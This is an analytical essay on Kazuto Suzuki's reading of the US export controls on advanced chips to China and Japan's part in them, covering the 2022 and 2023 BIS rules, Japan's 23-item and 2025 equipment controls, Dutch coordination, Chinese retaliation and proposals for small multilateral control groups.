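# Kazuto Suzuki on US Chip Export Controls against China and Japan's Part in Them

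## What the US controls do and what Suzuki thinks they are for

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, the machines that make them and American help in making them. Earlier US controls on technology exports to China had mostly targeted military users and uses, but many of the new ones covered the whole country. They also depended on the cooperation of other governments, above all those of Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies sell machines that Chinese chipmakers could buy instead of American ones.

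Kazuto Suzuki has followed the US controls from the Japanese side since their first months. He is a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo, directs the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, and advises METI, the ministry that runs Japan's export controls. He also worked on sanctions as a member of the UN panel of experts on Iran from 2013 to 2015. His views on the US controls appear mainly in a Japan Times article, *Why the semiconductor competition between the U.S. and China is significant* (2023); an essay in *The Post-October 7 World* (2023), a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS; and an interview with the ChinaTalk newsletter, *Japan's Economic Security Renaissance* (2024).

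### The chip supply chain

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors working together in data centres. A country that cannot buy or make those processors runs short of compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

Making a chip involves several countries. A design firm, often an American one such as Nvidia, lays out the circuit with specialised software. A factory prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, using machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. Other plants package and test the finished chips. Suzuki writes that the United States leads in design, Taiwan and South Korea in manufacturing advanced chips, and Japan, the United States and the Netherlands in production equipment. China trails in all these areas. It imports high-end chips from Taiwan and relies on Western countries for design data and machines.

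A factory's lithography machines determine which chips it can make at a bearable cost. Only the Dutch company ASML builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, and China cannot get them. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each layer several times, which is slower and leaves more room for error. *All In* (2023), a note on the controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, uses rough arithmetic to show why defects matter more for AI chips. A wafer holds about 600 of the small processors used in an iPhone 11, so twenty random defects that each spoil one processor leave a yield of 97 per cent. The same wafer holds only 66 of Nvidia's much larger A100 AI chips, so twenty defects cut the yield to 70 per cent. A country with older machines can therefore supply its phone makers long before it can supply its data centres at a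 reasonable price.

### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens.

The rule required a licence to send China any chip that combined a processing score of 4,800 with a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Tsuyoshi Kawase (2024), a law professor at Sophia University in Tokyo, reports these thresholds in *経済安全保障の時間枠組みとWTO安全保障例外* ("The time frame of economic security and the WTO security exception"). The rule also covered chips and computers bound for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined by a capacity of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion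 calculations per second) within a set volume.

To stop China from making such chips at home, BIS also controlled certain chipmaking equipment and then went after the factories themselves. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists what counts as an advanced plant:

- one making logic chips, which do the calculating, with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
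- one making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- one making NAND flash, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

An exporter who knows that goods under US jurisdiction will be used in production at such a plant needs a licence, however ordinary the goods. CISTEC, a Japanese information centre on trade controls, asked BIS how far this requirement extends and published the answers in *米国による対中輸出規制の著しい強化について* (2022) ("On the marked tightening of US export controls on China"). According to those answers, it covers even air conditioning and office furniture. BIS reviews applications for Chinese-owned plants with a presumption of denial, but decides case by case for plants in China that belong to American or allied companies.

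Another provision bars "U.S. persons" from helping an advanced Chinese chip plant without a licence, even if every item involved is foreign. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Washington had traditionally reserved this power for work on weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, call the extension a novel judgment, since BIS reasoned that supporting advanced chip production could amount to supporting such weapons.

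The foreign direct product rule lets Washington control sales of chips that never enter the United States. Under an older test, US rules applied to a foreign product if American parts made up more than a set share of it, usually 25 per cent. As CISTEC explains, that test did not cover the chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was making for Huawei, so in 2020 Washington turned to a test based on the tools used to produce a chip. If a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan uses American machines or design software, its chips count as direct products of US technology. Selling them requires an American licence if they also meet the performance thresholds and the seller knows that they are going to China. BIS wrote similar rules for goods going into Chinese supercomputers and for 28 named Chinese organisations. Allied countries were exempt from the equivalent rules against Russia but not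 from these, and even a sale from one Japanese company to another could need a licence if the product would end up with a listed Chinese buyer. By December 2024, Allen and Goldston write, BIS had extended the principle to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any US-origin chip, a category defined so broadly that it includes practically every chip in the world.

### What changed in October 2023

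Nvidia and Intel responded to the 2022 thresholds within months by releasing cut-down processors for the Chinese market, and BIS then rewrote the thresholds. As Rhodium Group explains, a chip now fell under the presumption of denial if its total processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a performance density (processing performance divided by the area of the chip) of at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a large one. BIS set the density threshold just below that of Nvidia's A100, which is 6.04. The new rules also covered the A800 and H800, Nvidia's chips for China. Chips just below the new thresholds required notification to BIS.

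The update also extended licensing requirements to more countries, and to companies anywhere whose parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS added two leading Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, to its list of restricted buyers. It claimed authority over certain foreign lithography machines with no American content, unless the exporting country had equivalent controls. It also extended the controls to older DUV machines by lowering the threshold for how precisely a machine aligns the wafer between exposures, the precision that repeated exposure depends on.

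### Suzuki's reading: protecting a lead

When President Biden took office in 2021, he ordered a review of four supply chains: chips, large batteries, pharmaceuticals and critical minerals. Suzuki begins by noting that chips differed from the other three, where the worry about relying on China was plain. Chinese producers had a third of the world market for storage batteries, 70 per cent of the market for battery materials such as lithium, and an estimated 80 per cent of the market for rare earths. The United States also relied heavily on China for active drug ingredients. But in chips, China depended on the United States, so a ban on selling them to China could not reduce American dependence on China.

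According to Suzuki, Washington wants to protect a technological lead by holding back China's chip industry while the US and its partners move ahead, so that China falls further behind in AI, supercomputing and quantum technology. American officials expect these technologies to determine the next generation of weapons, so they tie technological superiority directly to military superiority. That would also explain why the controls do not cover ordinary chips.

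In January 2023, Suzuki wrote that the date of the controls would probably be remembered as "10/7", much as September 11 is remembered as 9/11. Hamas's attack on Israel that October gave the date another meaning. He also sees chips as the clearest case of the "Thucydides trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the likelihood of conflict when a rising power challenges a dominant one. The comparison explains why Washington would bend its own free-trade principles, but does little to explain why it set the thresholds where it did. Suzuki makes a more concrete argument in his CSIS essay. Many in Japan had seen Donald Trump's tariffs as protectionism presented as security policy. The October controls reduced American companies' sales, and Suzuki took that as a sign that Washington's security concerns were sincere.

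Suzuki's claim about dependence needs a small correction. Kawase notes that the United States relies on Taiwan, Singapore and also China to assemble, test and package chips. BIS knew this, and its 2022 rule included a temporary licence so that companies could keep doing such work in China for customers elsewhere. But the licence was meant to limit a side effect of the rule, so the correction does not undermine his main point. The larger gap in his account is surveillance. BIS gives human rights abuses as a separate reason for the controls, and the aim of keeping a military lead does not by itself explain very well why its 28 organisations include the camera maker Dahua and the facial-recognition company Megvii.

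### Sanctions, weapons and the oil embargo

Suzuki told ChinaTalk that "we are not sanctioning China." He argued that sanctions on Russia punish it for starting a war, whereas the chip controls are an attempt to keep technological superiority. Apart from the "bar on advanced semiconductors," he said, trade with China carries on. China was still Japan's largest trading partner.

That last line understates the scope of the rules, which extend to machines, engineers and office chairs. The distinction of purpose is sounder, because a government that imposes sanctions to change another's behaviour normally indicates what would end them, and BIS attached no such condition to the 2022 rule.

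Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, raised the American oil embargo on Japan, which many historians connect with the attack on Pearl Harbor. He asked whether China might also decide to strike while it still can. Suzuki accepts that the embargo helped drive Imperial Japan towards the resources of South-East Asia, but he rejects the parallel because "the degree of dependence is the defining factor." Japan then depended on the outside world for oil, rubber and nearly everything else, he argues, while China has large reserves and has found new food suppliers in Brazil and Argentina.

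This argument is persuasive that the controls won't make China as desperate as Japan was, because a lack of A100s would not halt an economy the way a lack of oil would have halted Japan's. It is less persuasive about escalation, Schneider's other worry. Roosevelt's restrictions also began with a narrow set of military goods, and Chinese leaders might conclude that more restrictions will follow whatever they do. Suzuki also says that China's dependence is heavy in the one sector under export controls.

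Arrian Ebrahimi, the co-host, was then studying in Beijing and reported that many people there saw the controls as "a modern economic weapon". He said scholars were studying how Russia had turned to self-sufficiency after the 2014 sanctions, in case China faced the same. This is one student's impression, and Schneider wondered whether the academics just wanted headlines. Yet Suzuki had come close to the same view a few months earlier, when he wrote in the CSIS essay that Washington was ready to turn American technology and economic power into "weapons" for competing with China. The two statements are consistent only if a weapon can be used to keep an opponent behind without punishing it, and nobody in Beijing has much reason to care about that difference. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (2026) describes Washington's later decision to allow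 conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip while China suspended its stricter rare-earth controls. That decision has made the US controls look more like a bargaining tool than Suzuki allowed.

### Small yard or largest lead

American officials have described the policy in two ways that are in tension. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, often spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on very few things. In September 2022 he also said that in advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Kawase (2025), in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions on China*, asks which description fits the rules and whether trade law permits both.

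The controls cover a fairly narrow range of products. They leave out legacy chips, and the 2023 update made allowances for some consumer chips. But for the products they do cover, the rules hardly distinguish military from civilian use. CISTEC warned Japanese exporters that purely civilian uses fall under the controls. BIS defends this by saying that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and defence industry, makes the two hard to separate. But BIS also wrote that the ability to produce these chips within China would itself be contrary to American security interests, which is an objection to the capability, whoever uses it. The thresholds for factories also stay at 16 or 14 nanometres while the rest of the world advances, so China's gap with other countries grows even if BIS does nothing. On this evidence, the text of the rules supports Suzuki's view that they are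 meant to keep China behind in a few technologies, chosen for their military use.

That reading makes the rules harder to defend at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where China has brought a complaint. Kawase thinks the controls probably breach the ban on quantitative restrictions in Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so the case depends on the security exception in Article XXI. One clause covers measures taken in "war or other emergency in international relations". WTO panels have read this as actual or potential armed conflict, or at least a crisis grave enough to break relations between states. Kawase sees no such emergency between the United States and China, whose presidents held a friendly summit in November 2023.

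The other clause that might apply covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment. The trade lawyer Mona Pinchis-Paulsen argues that its drafters deliberately left it vague to allow for long-term security planning. Kawase reads it more narrowly, as covering only trade whose purpose is to supply armed forces. If the mere possibility of military use were enough, the clause would excuse almost any restriction, including Trump's steel tariffs. A rule that stopped chips on their way to the Chinese army might pass this test, but one that keeps a whole country's industry behind would be hard to justify. Kawase doubts that WTO members could agree to amend a text that dates from 1946, and suggests that they instead work towards a loose common understanding in the organisation's councils and committees.

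## Why Japan followed, and what it cost

The October 2022 controls soon became a problem for Japan too, because Japanese toolmakers could replace American suppliers in China. Suzuki gives his fullest account of the Japanese response in his CSIS essay. He writes that the White House told Tokyo about the rules several weeks ahead, but that this left too little time to work out their effects.

Suzuki writes that the purpose of the US rules shocked Tokyo more than any harm to Japanese companies did. Japan had built its export controls to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and now its main ally was using export controls to put pressure on one country. He reports a worry that Japan might one day have to do the same. Japan had tried this once, against South Korea in 2019, and Suzuki considers the result a failure.

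Tokyo was already familiar with the idea of joint controls, however. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) ("Outline of the draft ordinance adding 23 items of chipmaking equipment") notes that a government advisory committee had proposed coordination with like-minded countries in June 2021. Lee, in *US-Japan alliance restricting vital tech exports to China risks ‘major impact’*, cites a Yomiuri newspaper report that Tokyo and Washington were considering a shared framework for technology exports to China. Although Tokyo was prepared to discuss joint rules, Washington presented it with rules that were already finished.

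### Relief, then pressure

Relief followed the shock, because no factory in Japan made logic chips as advanced as those the rules covered. Suzuki adds that the October measure applied only to "U.S. persons", and that companies using American technology were safe if they sold China only general-purpose chips. While Tokyo was still considering Washington's request, Ryall quoted him in *Japan mulls US push to restrict chip exports without harming ties* as saying that new Japanese rules would only formalise existing practice and would not be a big issue for the country's chip companies.

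CISTEC, the Japanese trade-control centre, had told exporters something quite different within three weeks of the announcement. Its *米国が著しく強化した対中輸出規制についての補足的QA風解説* (2022) ("Supplementary Q&A on the greatly tightened US export controls on China") begins by explaining that the rules do not mainly affect American companies. The foreign direct product rule applied directly to Japanese exporters. Even a Japanese machine outside American jurisdiction could become hard to support, because nobody could supply an advanced Chinese plant with American spare parts for it, including parts already stored in Japan or China. American employees of a Japanese company could not help ship, install, run or maintain it. If a seller did not know whether a Chinese plant made advanced chips, many tools and materials under US jurisdiction also needed a licence, so the line between advanced and ordinary chips protected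 toolmakers less than Suzuki implies. CISTEC also expected Japanese exports to suffer as Chinese customers cut production.

CISTEC was right about the law, and Suzuki's "U.S. persons" point is wrong as a description of the whole package. He was closer on the business effects, at least at first. Sales in China by Tokyo Electron, Japan's leading maker of chipmaking equipment, grew substantially over the next two years, according to *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024). Chinese factories were stockpiling less advanced machines in case Washington restricted those too.

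CISTEC's most useful warning was that Washington would look harshly on foreign companies that took over sales from their US rivals, a practice known as backfilling, because it had imposed something close to sanctions on its own companies. Japanese toolmakers had already faced requests to go along in 2018, when the Trump administration cut off the Chinese memory maker JHICC. CISTEC also reminded exporters of the lesson from a Cold War scandal over illegal exports, that a sale can threaten a company's survival if it becomes a political issue, even if it broke no law.

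Suzuki calls the assumption that Japan would escape "naive". American toolmakers complained that Japanese and Dutch competitors were profiting unfairly from the rules. Companies such as Tokyo Electron relied on their own technology, so the American rules did not stop many of their sales. The Chinese market for such equipment was worth an estimated $22 billion a year. Washington urged the Japanese and Dutch governments to act. Suzuki writes that neither wanted China's military to have advanced chips, but both hesitated to restrict private companies for political ends in the world's fastest-growing chip market.

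### The 23 items

In January 2023 Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reached an understanding on restricting equipment for advanced chips. Takenaka and Kelly (2023) reported soon afterwards, in *Japan may opt for milder chip-equipment curbs on China than U.S*, that an influential ruling-party lawmaker expected Japan's restrictions to be milder than the US ones. METI published a draft ordinance on 31 March, issued the final version on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July.

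The three governments reached their understanding four months before May, when METI issued the final rule and when Suzuki dates the agreement. He persuasively explains why the negotiation took so long. A rule cannot define a machine by node, as it can a chip, so METI had to work through the equipment type by type while negotiating with both Washington and Japanese companies.

The following breakdown comes from METI's summary of the ordinance and CISTEC's list. A mask here is the plate that carries the circuit pattern for lithography.

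| Step | Items | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities from wafers, including under vacuum |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down thin films, for example of cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that use heat to remove gaps inside a film |
| Lithography | 4 | DUV immersion machines; coating and developing machines for EUV; protective covers for EUV masks, and machines that make the covers |
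| Etching | 3 | Machines for three-dimensional chip structures, for etching with liquid chemicals, and for fine, deep etching |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

The total is 23, but counting only the entries under item 17 of the ordinance gives 22, because METI listed the covers for EUV masks separately, under item 17-2.

Japan's list was broader than the American one. CISTEC calculated that a single Japanese deposition item covered at least 95 per cent of the deposition equipment that BIS had listed in October 2022. Japan's other ten deposition items were not in that American entry. Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* reported in July 2023 that Washington would probably update its rules, partly to match the broader Japanese list. But the American rules also restricted services and unlisted goods for advanced plants, which the Japanese ordinance did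 not.

### Licences for every destination

The ordinance does not name China. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, the minister can require a licence for exports that might disturb international peace and security. Suzuki explains that METI had legal difficulty using this system against a particular country for strategic reasons, because it was meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. METI therefore required a licence to export the 23 items to any country.

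The type of licence an exporter needs depends on the destination. For 42 countries and regions, exporters can use a general licence that covers many shipments. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control regime, except Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. For about 160 others, including China, exporters need an individual licence. Suzuki expected METI to block exports to China "on an operational basis", by not issuing licences.

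Officials described a looser practice. One told Reuters that Japan was not applying the American presumption of denial and would allow exports whenever possible. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, said that the measure was not a ban and that METI would look at the risk of military use. Officials had good reason to make the controls sound mild, because China was paying attention. But Suzuki offers no record of refusals, so his statement is best taken as an informed adviser's forecast.

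The law may not be the only reason for the neutral wording. Tech Wire Asia's *Japan remains in a state of limbo* (2023), citing the news agency Kyodo, reported that Tokyo did not name China in order to reduce the risk of retaliation. A Japanese industry official asked Reuters, "What advantage is there to making someone lose face?"

Nishimura said that Japan's move was not in coordination with the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023). In CISTEC's account of the same press conference, his denial was narrower. He said that Japan was not aligning with the October rules or following them, though he had exchanged views with the American and Dutch governments, among others.

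The narrower version is defensible, since Japan wrote its own list under its own law, but the broader one is hard to believe. Nishimura had earlier confirmed that METI was holding hearings with companies based on its talks with Washington, and METI wrote in its summary that it took account of other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. Suzuki's account, in which American pressure led to a three-way agreement and then to the 23 items, fits these facts much better.

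### The 2025 extension

American pressure continued after the ordinance. Leonard and colleagues report that in 2024 Washington wanted Tokyo Electron to stop repairing restricted machines already in China, and wanted Japan to match a new round of American controls. American officials had not used the foreign direct product rule against Japan in these talks, but they would not rule it out.

In September 2024 METI revised the thresholds and other specifications for seven of the 23 items, citing the need for a level playing field. It then drafted many additions to the control list, which took effect on 28 May 2025. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) describes tighter restrictions on testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and chips.

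Several additions in METI's guide to the 2025 revision concern the repeated DUV exposures that Chinese factories use in place of EUV. METI now controls software for designing chips made this way. It also controls upgrades that reduce a DUV immersion machine's alignment error to 2.4 nanometres or less, improve its resolution to a set level and raise its hourly output by at least 1 per cent. Other additions cover etching, deposition, annealing and wafer inspection.

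METI also listed advanced AI chips. Its measure of processing performance multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip with two processors, each performing 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. The Japanese control starts at 6,000, compared with 4,800 in the American rule of 2022, and both use the same threshold for data transfer rate.

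### A convenient excuse

None of this caused much public argument in Japan. Suzuki observes that neither the large business federations nor the chip equipment association openly opposed the 2023 agreement, and that the Diet, Japan's parliament, did not take it up. METI can change the control list by ordinance, without a vote, and Japanese companies seldom lobby in public because they settle such matters directly with the ministry. Suzuki concedes that toolmakers were not entirely satisfied, but sees a general consensus that security required the measures.

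That consensus is hard to check, because private talks would look much the same from outside whether companies agreed or had merely given up. Reuters asked six toolmakers about the rules in July 2023. Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric expected a limited effect, Advantest said the rules did not affect its products, and Nikon, Canon and Screen did not respond. An analyst at Macquarie told Ryall that manufacturers were "very concerned" about the American request and would go as far as the rules allowed.

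In his ChinaTalk interview with Schneider, Suzuki said American pressure was "a good excuse" for the government to accept limits on equipment exports. In the CSIS essay, he explains that government rules help company managers in a similar way. Managers struggle to justify to shareholders giving up cheap Chinese supplies or profitable Chinese sales, and with a rule in place they don't have to make that decision themselves. But he also complained that Japan was "hiding behind the United States too much" when it confronts China.

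This seems to me the most revealing part of his account, though it sits awkwardly with Nishimura's press conference.

A minister who says Japan is not following Washington cannot also blame Washington in public, so METI must have used that excuse privately, in its talks with companies.

Suzuki has since set a higher standard for public consent. Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) argue in *Critical Conditions* that intervention in markets is democratically legitimate and politically sustainable only where the public accepts the need for it. They call for the state and society to keep discussing which dependencies matter. An ordinance that the Diet never debated would have trouble meeting that standard.

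### Retaliation

In the CSIS essay, Suzuki called the extent of Chinese retaliation the first key question for Japan. By April 2024 he was telling Schneider that fear of retaliation was "not a major theory in Japan". He argued that China uses economic coercion to promote its own policies anyway, so it makes little difference whether a given measure counts as retaliation. His main example was from 2010, when China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan after the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near the disputed Senkaku Islands.

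The 2024 statement is hard to accept as a report of Japanese opinion. The year before, Reuters had found officials worried about a Chinese ban on Japanese electric cars. Less than five months after the interview, Leonard and colleagues reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Tokyo that China might cut off minerals essential for making cars. Suzuki's statement is more plausible as a judgment of what decided policy, since METI went ahead with the 2025 extension despite the threats.

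China's controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, began in August 2023, just after Japan's ordinance came into force. A report on Nordot described them as apparent retaliation for the American chip restrictions. Suzuki suspects that China was also aiming at Japan as the weaker link, but his evidence is the timing, and the controls named no country. China was probably responding to the chip controls in general, and it is unclear how much Japan did to provoke the response.

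The 2024 threats were directly about Japan's chip controls. When METI issued the extension in April 2025, China promised "necessary measures", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan’s Chips Export Controls* (2025). China imposed broad restrictions on Japan only in January 2026, and DW's *China squeezes Japan on dual-use exports amid Taiwan spat* (2026) connects them with a dispute about Taiwan. China also limited exports of dichlorosilane, a chemical used in making chips, so it targeted the chip industry even though chip controls were not its stated reason.

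According to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, China put 20 Japanese companies and organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list in February 2026. In June it added 20 more to each, with the National Institute for Defense Studies among those on the control list. Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's reason as Japan's "neo-militarism", including its deployment of offensive weapons, and does not mention chip controls.

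The events of 2026 therefore support Suzuki's view that China will coerce Japan whatever Japan does about chips. But chip controls may still add to the risk. Chinese officials tied their 2024 threat to a specific Japanese decision, and companies such as Toyota had to plan for it.

### Strategic indispensability

Suzuki wants Japan to hold technologies that other countries cannot do without, so that they hesitate to use economic coercion. He calls this strategic indispensability, and he described it to Schneider as a sort of tit-for-tat deterrent. It is also official policy, and METI slides from April 2025 list it alongside greater autonomy among the aims of Japan's 2022 economic security law. By then, the government had set aside 2.4 trillion yen to secure supplies of 12 kinds of goods and 500 billion yen to develop 50 critical technologies.

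For chips, Suzuki wants tighter screening of foreign investment, and he approves of a government-backed fund's purchase of JSR, a maker of chip materials. He wants continued state support for Rapidus, a new company that aims to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. He also wants more engineers, since TSMC's new plant in Kumamoto has already driven up wages and drawn skilled staff away from elsewhere.

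But export controls erode the advantage this strategy depends on. A Chinese factory that cannot count on Japanese machines has a strong reason to help a Chinese supplier replace them. Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at Toyo Securities, predicted in The Spokesman-Review in 2023 that China would be forced to develop its own machines. By early 2026 China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales had fallen to 27 per cent, from 50 per cent in spring 2024, according to Nikkei Asia figures in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026). Japan's strength in equipment also did not prevent the Chinese restrictions of 2026, though it may have helped to keep them narrow.

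Japan's indispensability has also had mixed effects on its relations with Washington. The United States could not close off the Chinese market without Japanese toolmakers, so it pressed Japan but also had to negotiate with it. US plans in 2024 still included an exemption for allies.

Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki ask whether a state has both the ability and the motive to exploit a dependency, and how easily supply and demand would adapt if it did. This is a better test than whether the state holds a chokepoint. Their 2026 paper is also more cautious about industrial policy than Suzuki was in 2023, when he declared the era of neoliberalism over and wanted the government "fully involved" in the chip industry. He and his co-authors now want intervention to be as limited and temporary as possible, with allies and neutral countries helping to build broad, competitive markets. However, they apply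 their test to American dependencies and leave open what such restraint would mean for Rapidus.

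## One country, a few, or all: who should set the controls

Suzuki told Schneider that until METI listed the 23 items in 2023, Japan had never restricted anything without a decision by an international regime. He expects more controls of this kind and wants a small group of countries to agree on them.

### Why Suzuki gave up on Wassenaar

Japan had taken its export control list from four regimes. Three, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, deal respectively with nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Suzuki calls it the centrepiece of Japan's dual-use controls.

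Suzuki argues that Wassenaar's members can talk but will decide nothing, because decisions need unanimity and Russia is a member. Japan still needs controls that work, but acting alone went badly in 2019, when it took South Korea off its list of trusted destinations and required individual licences for three items, including hydrogen fluoride. He writes in his CSIS essay that South Korea responded by strengthening its own production. The remaining option is what he calls minilateral frameworks, in which a few like-minded supplier countries set the rules. He described the arrangement between Japan, the United States and the Netherlands as a start, "but it's not very convincing", and wanted about 10 to 15 countries.

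Russia's membership only partly explains Wassenaar's problems. In the South Korean essay in the CSIS collection that Allen introduces, Wonho Yeon notes that Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2021 to control chip design software and a material for high-power chips. Russia was already a member then, two months before it invaded Ukraine. In the German essay, Ringhof and Kleinhans report that Berlin also blames procedures too slow to keep up with technology. Suzuki's group of 15 could be slow as well. He gave Schneider no list of members or voting rule, and if the group required unanimity, each member would have the veto that Russia has now.

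### The weakest link

Schneider asked Suzuki about press reports on DMG Mori, a German-Japanese machine tool maker whose machines had turned up in Chinese atomic development and Russian artillery production. Suzuki said there was an agreement with Washington to control the machine, and the Japanese authorities stopped exports, but German officials, out of "laziness", let the machine through. He concluded that China, or any other determined buyer, will look for the country with the weakest controls, so a member's most important duty is not to be "the weakest link".

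This is one adviser's account, and it makes the ministry he advises look good. German officials told Ringhof and Kleinhans that Berlin had become stricter about dual-use exports to China since 2018. But even if every detail is right, the case is awkward for Suzuki, because by his own account the governments had already agreed on the machine and the failure came afterwards, in licensing. Adding a member closes off another source of supply, but it also adds a licensing office that might approve a sale.

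For chipmaking equipment, the extra members would probably be worth that risk. The German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's lithography machines, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser for the EUV models. Many smaller German firms sell components for chipmaking equipment, and they often do substantial business in China. A Chinese company trying to build its own lithography machine would want such parts, and Germany is outside the three-country arrangement.

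### How the Dutch came to agree

Rem Korteweg's essay on the Netherlands, in the same collection, shows how much that arrangement owed to American pressure. In late 2018 ASML sought a licence to send two EUV machines to China. Washington learned of the sale through Wassenaar, which already listed EUV. It tried to block the sale under American rules, but the machines contained too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then raised the matter in The Hague in June 2019, and in July Prime Minister Mark Rutte was reportedly given an intelligence report on it at the White House. The Dutch government did not renew the licence. Its defence ministry set out the security reasons in writing more than a year later.

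Dutch officials considered the older DUV machines less sensitive, and ASML argued that the technology had already spread widely, including to China. After October 2022, American officials went to The Hague to ask for restrictions on these machines too. Rutte met President Biden on 17 January 2023, and the national security advisers of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan met ten days later.

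In June 2023 the Dutch government announced licence requirements for EUV machines, two types of DUV immersion machine, and equipment for several methods of laying down thin films. The rules took effect in September, though ASML expected to keep shipping DUV machines under existing licences until January 2024. Chinese customers bought more before the restrictions took full effect, and ASML's sales to China in the first half of 2023 were 64.8 per cent higher than a year earlier.

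Dutch policymakers say they would have reached the same conclusions by themselves, given more time. Korteweg doubts they would have adopted these rules without American pressure, and the order of events supports his view. The small group that Suzuki calls a start exists only because Washington acted first, so a small group and Washington acting alone are not neatly separate options.

### What Washington, Berlin and Seoul want

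In Allen's account, the United States considers allied controls essential because foreign companies would otherwise make the sales to China that US companies give up. US companies would lose revenue, and the security benefit would soon disappear. Supporters of a tougher policy want Washington to impose its own rules on machines from allied countries if persuasion fails. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls this closing "the allied gap".

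One weakness of this approach is that it gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts and technology. The US Semiconductor Industry Association warned BIS about this, and Ringhof and Kleinhans describe German suppliers that may already have been reacting. Merck, a German maker of chip chemicals, said it was trying to limit imports of raw materials into China, especially from the United States.

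German officials objected mainly on grounds of legitimacy. They thought that countries outside the regimes were more likely to accept restrictions that had broad international agreement. They feared that controls by one country or a few would support China's claim that the West wants to hold back developing countries. Germany kept only about 20 dual-use technologies on its national list beyond those agreed in the regimes. It also regarded most unilateral measures as ineffective in the long run and contrary to trade law.

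But the regime's legitimacy is of limited use if it cannot add new machines to its list, and the German government had begun to accept this. Germany's 2023 China strategy supported closer cooperation on export controls among the G7 and other partners. German officials had also concluded from the Dutch case that European governments should coordinate so that the United States could not press them one at a time.

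South Korea complained that it was left out of the talks between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, even though Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and depended on a one-year American reprieve to keep using US equipment there. Yeon writes that this "should never happen again". He wants South Korea included in the discussions from the start, and the discussions kept quiet so that politicians in either country cannot exploit them.

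Suzuki wants a small group so that controls will be effective, whereas Yeon hopes that members could use it to moderate American demands. A group with both aims might still work, but it would agree on fewer controls than Washington wants.

### One machine under three sets of rules

The American, Japanese and Dutch rules looked similar on paper by late 2023. The table compares their main features.

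| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment listed | Certain tools for advanced logic and memory chips | 23 items, from cleaning to inspection | EUV, two types of DUV immersion machine, some deposition tools |
| Unlisted goods for advanced plants | Licence needed if the seller knows the use | Outside the 2023 ordinance | Outside the 2023 measures |
| Named Chinese buyers | Yes, with special rules for 28 organisations | None in the ordinance | None in the measures |
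| Repair of installed machines | Limits on American staff and parts at advanced plants | No limits on Japanese citizens living abroad | ASML moved some repair work to China |
| Legal basis | Security controls that extend to foreign-made goods | Foreign exchange law built around non-proliferation | EU rule allowing national controls for public security |

The differences between US and Japanese export controls matter for DUV immersion machines. ASML and Nikon have an overwhelming share of this market, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Nikon needs a licence from METI to sell a listed model from Japan to a Chinese factory. But if Nikon sells the machine, with a licence, to a buyer in another country who then resells it to China, Japanese law does not cover the resale. METI can ask Nikon to promise to report the resale,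 but cannot punish it for breaking that promise. A Japanese engineer who lives abroad can also help the Chinese factory without METI's permission.

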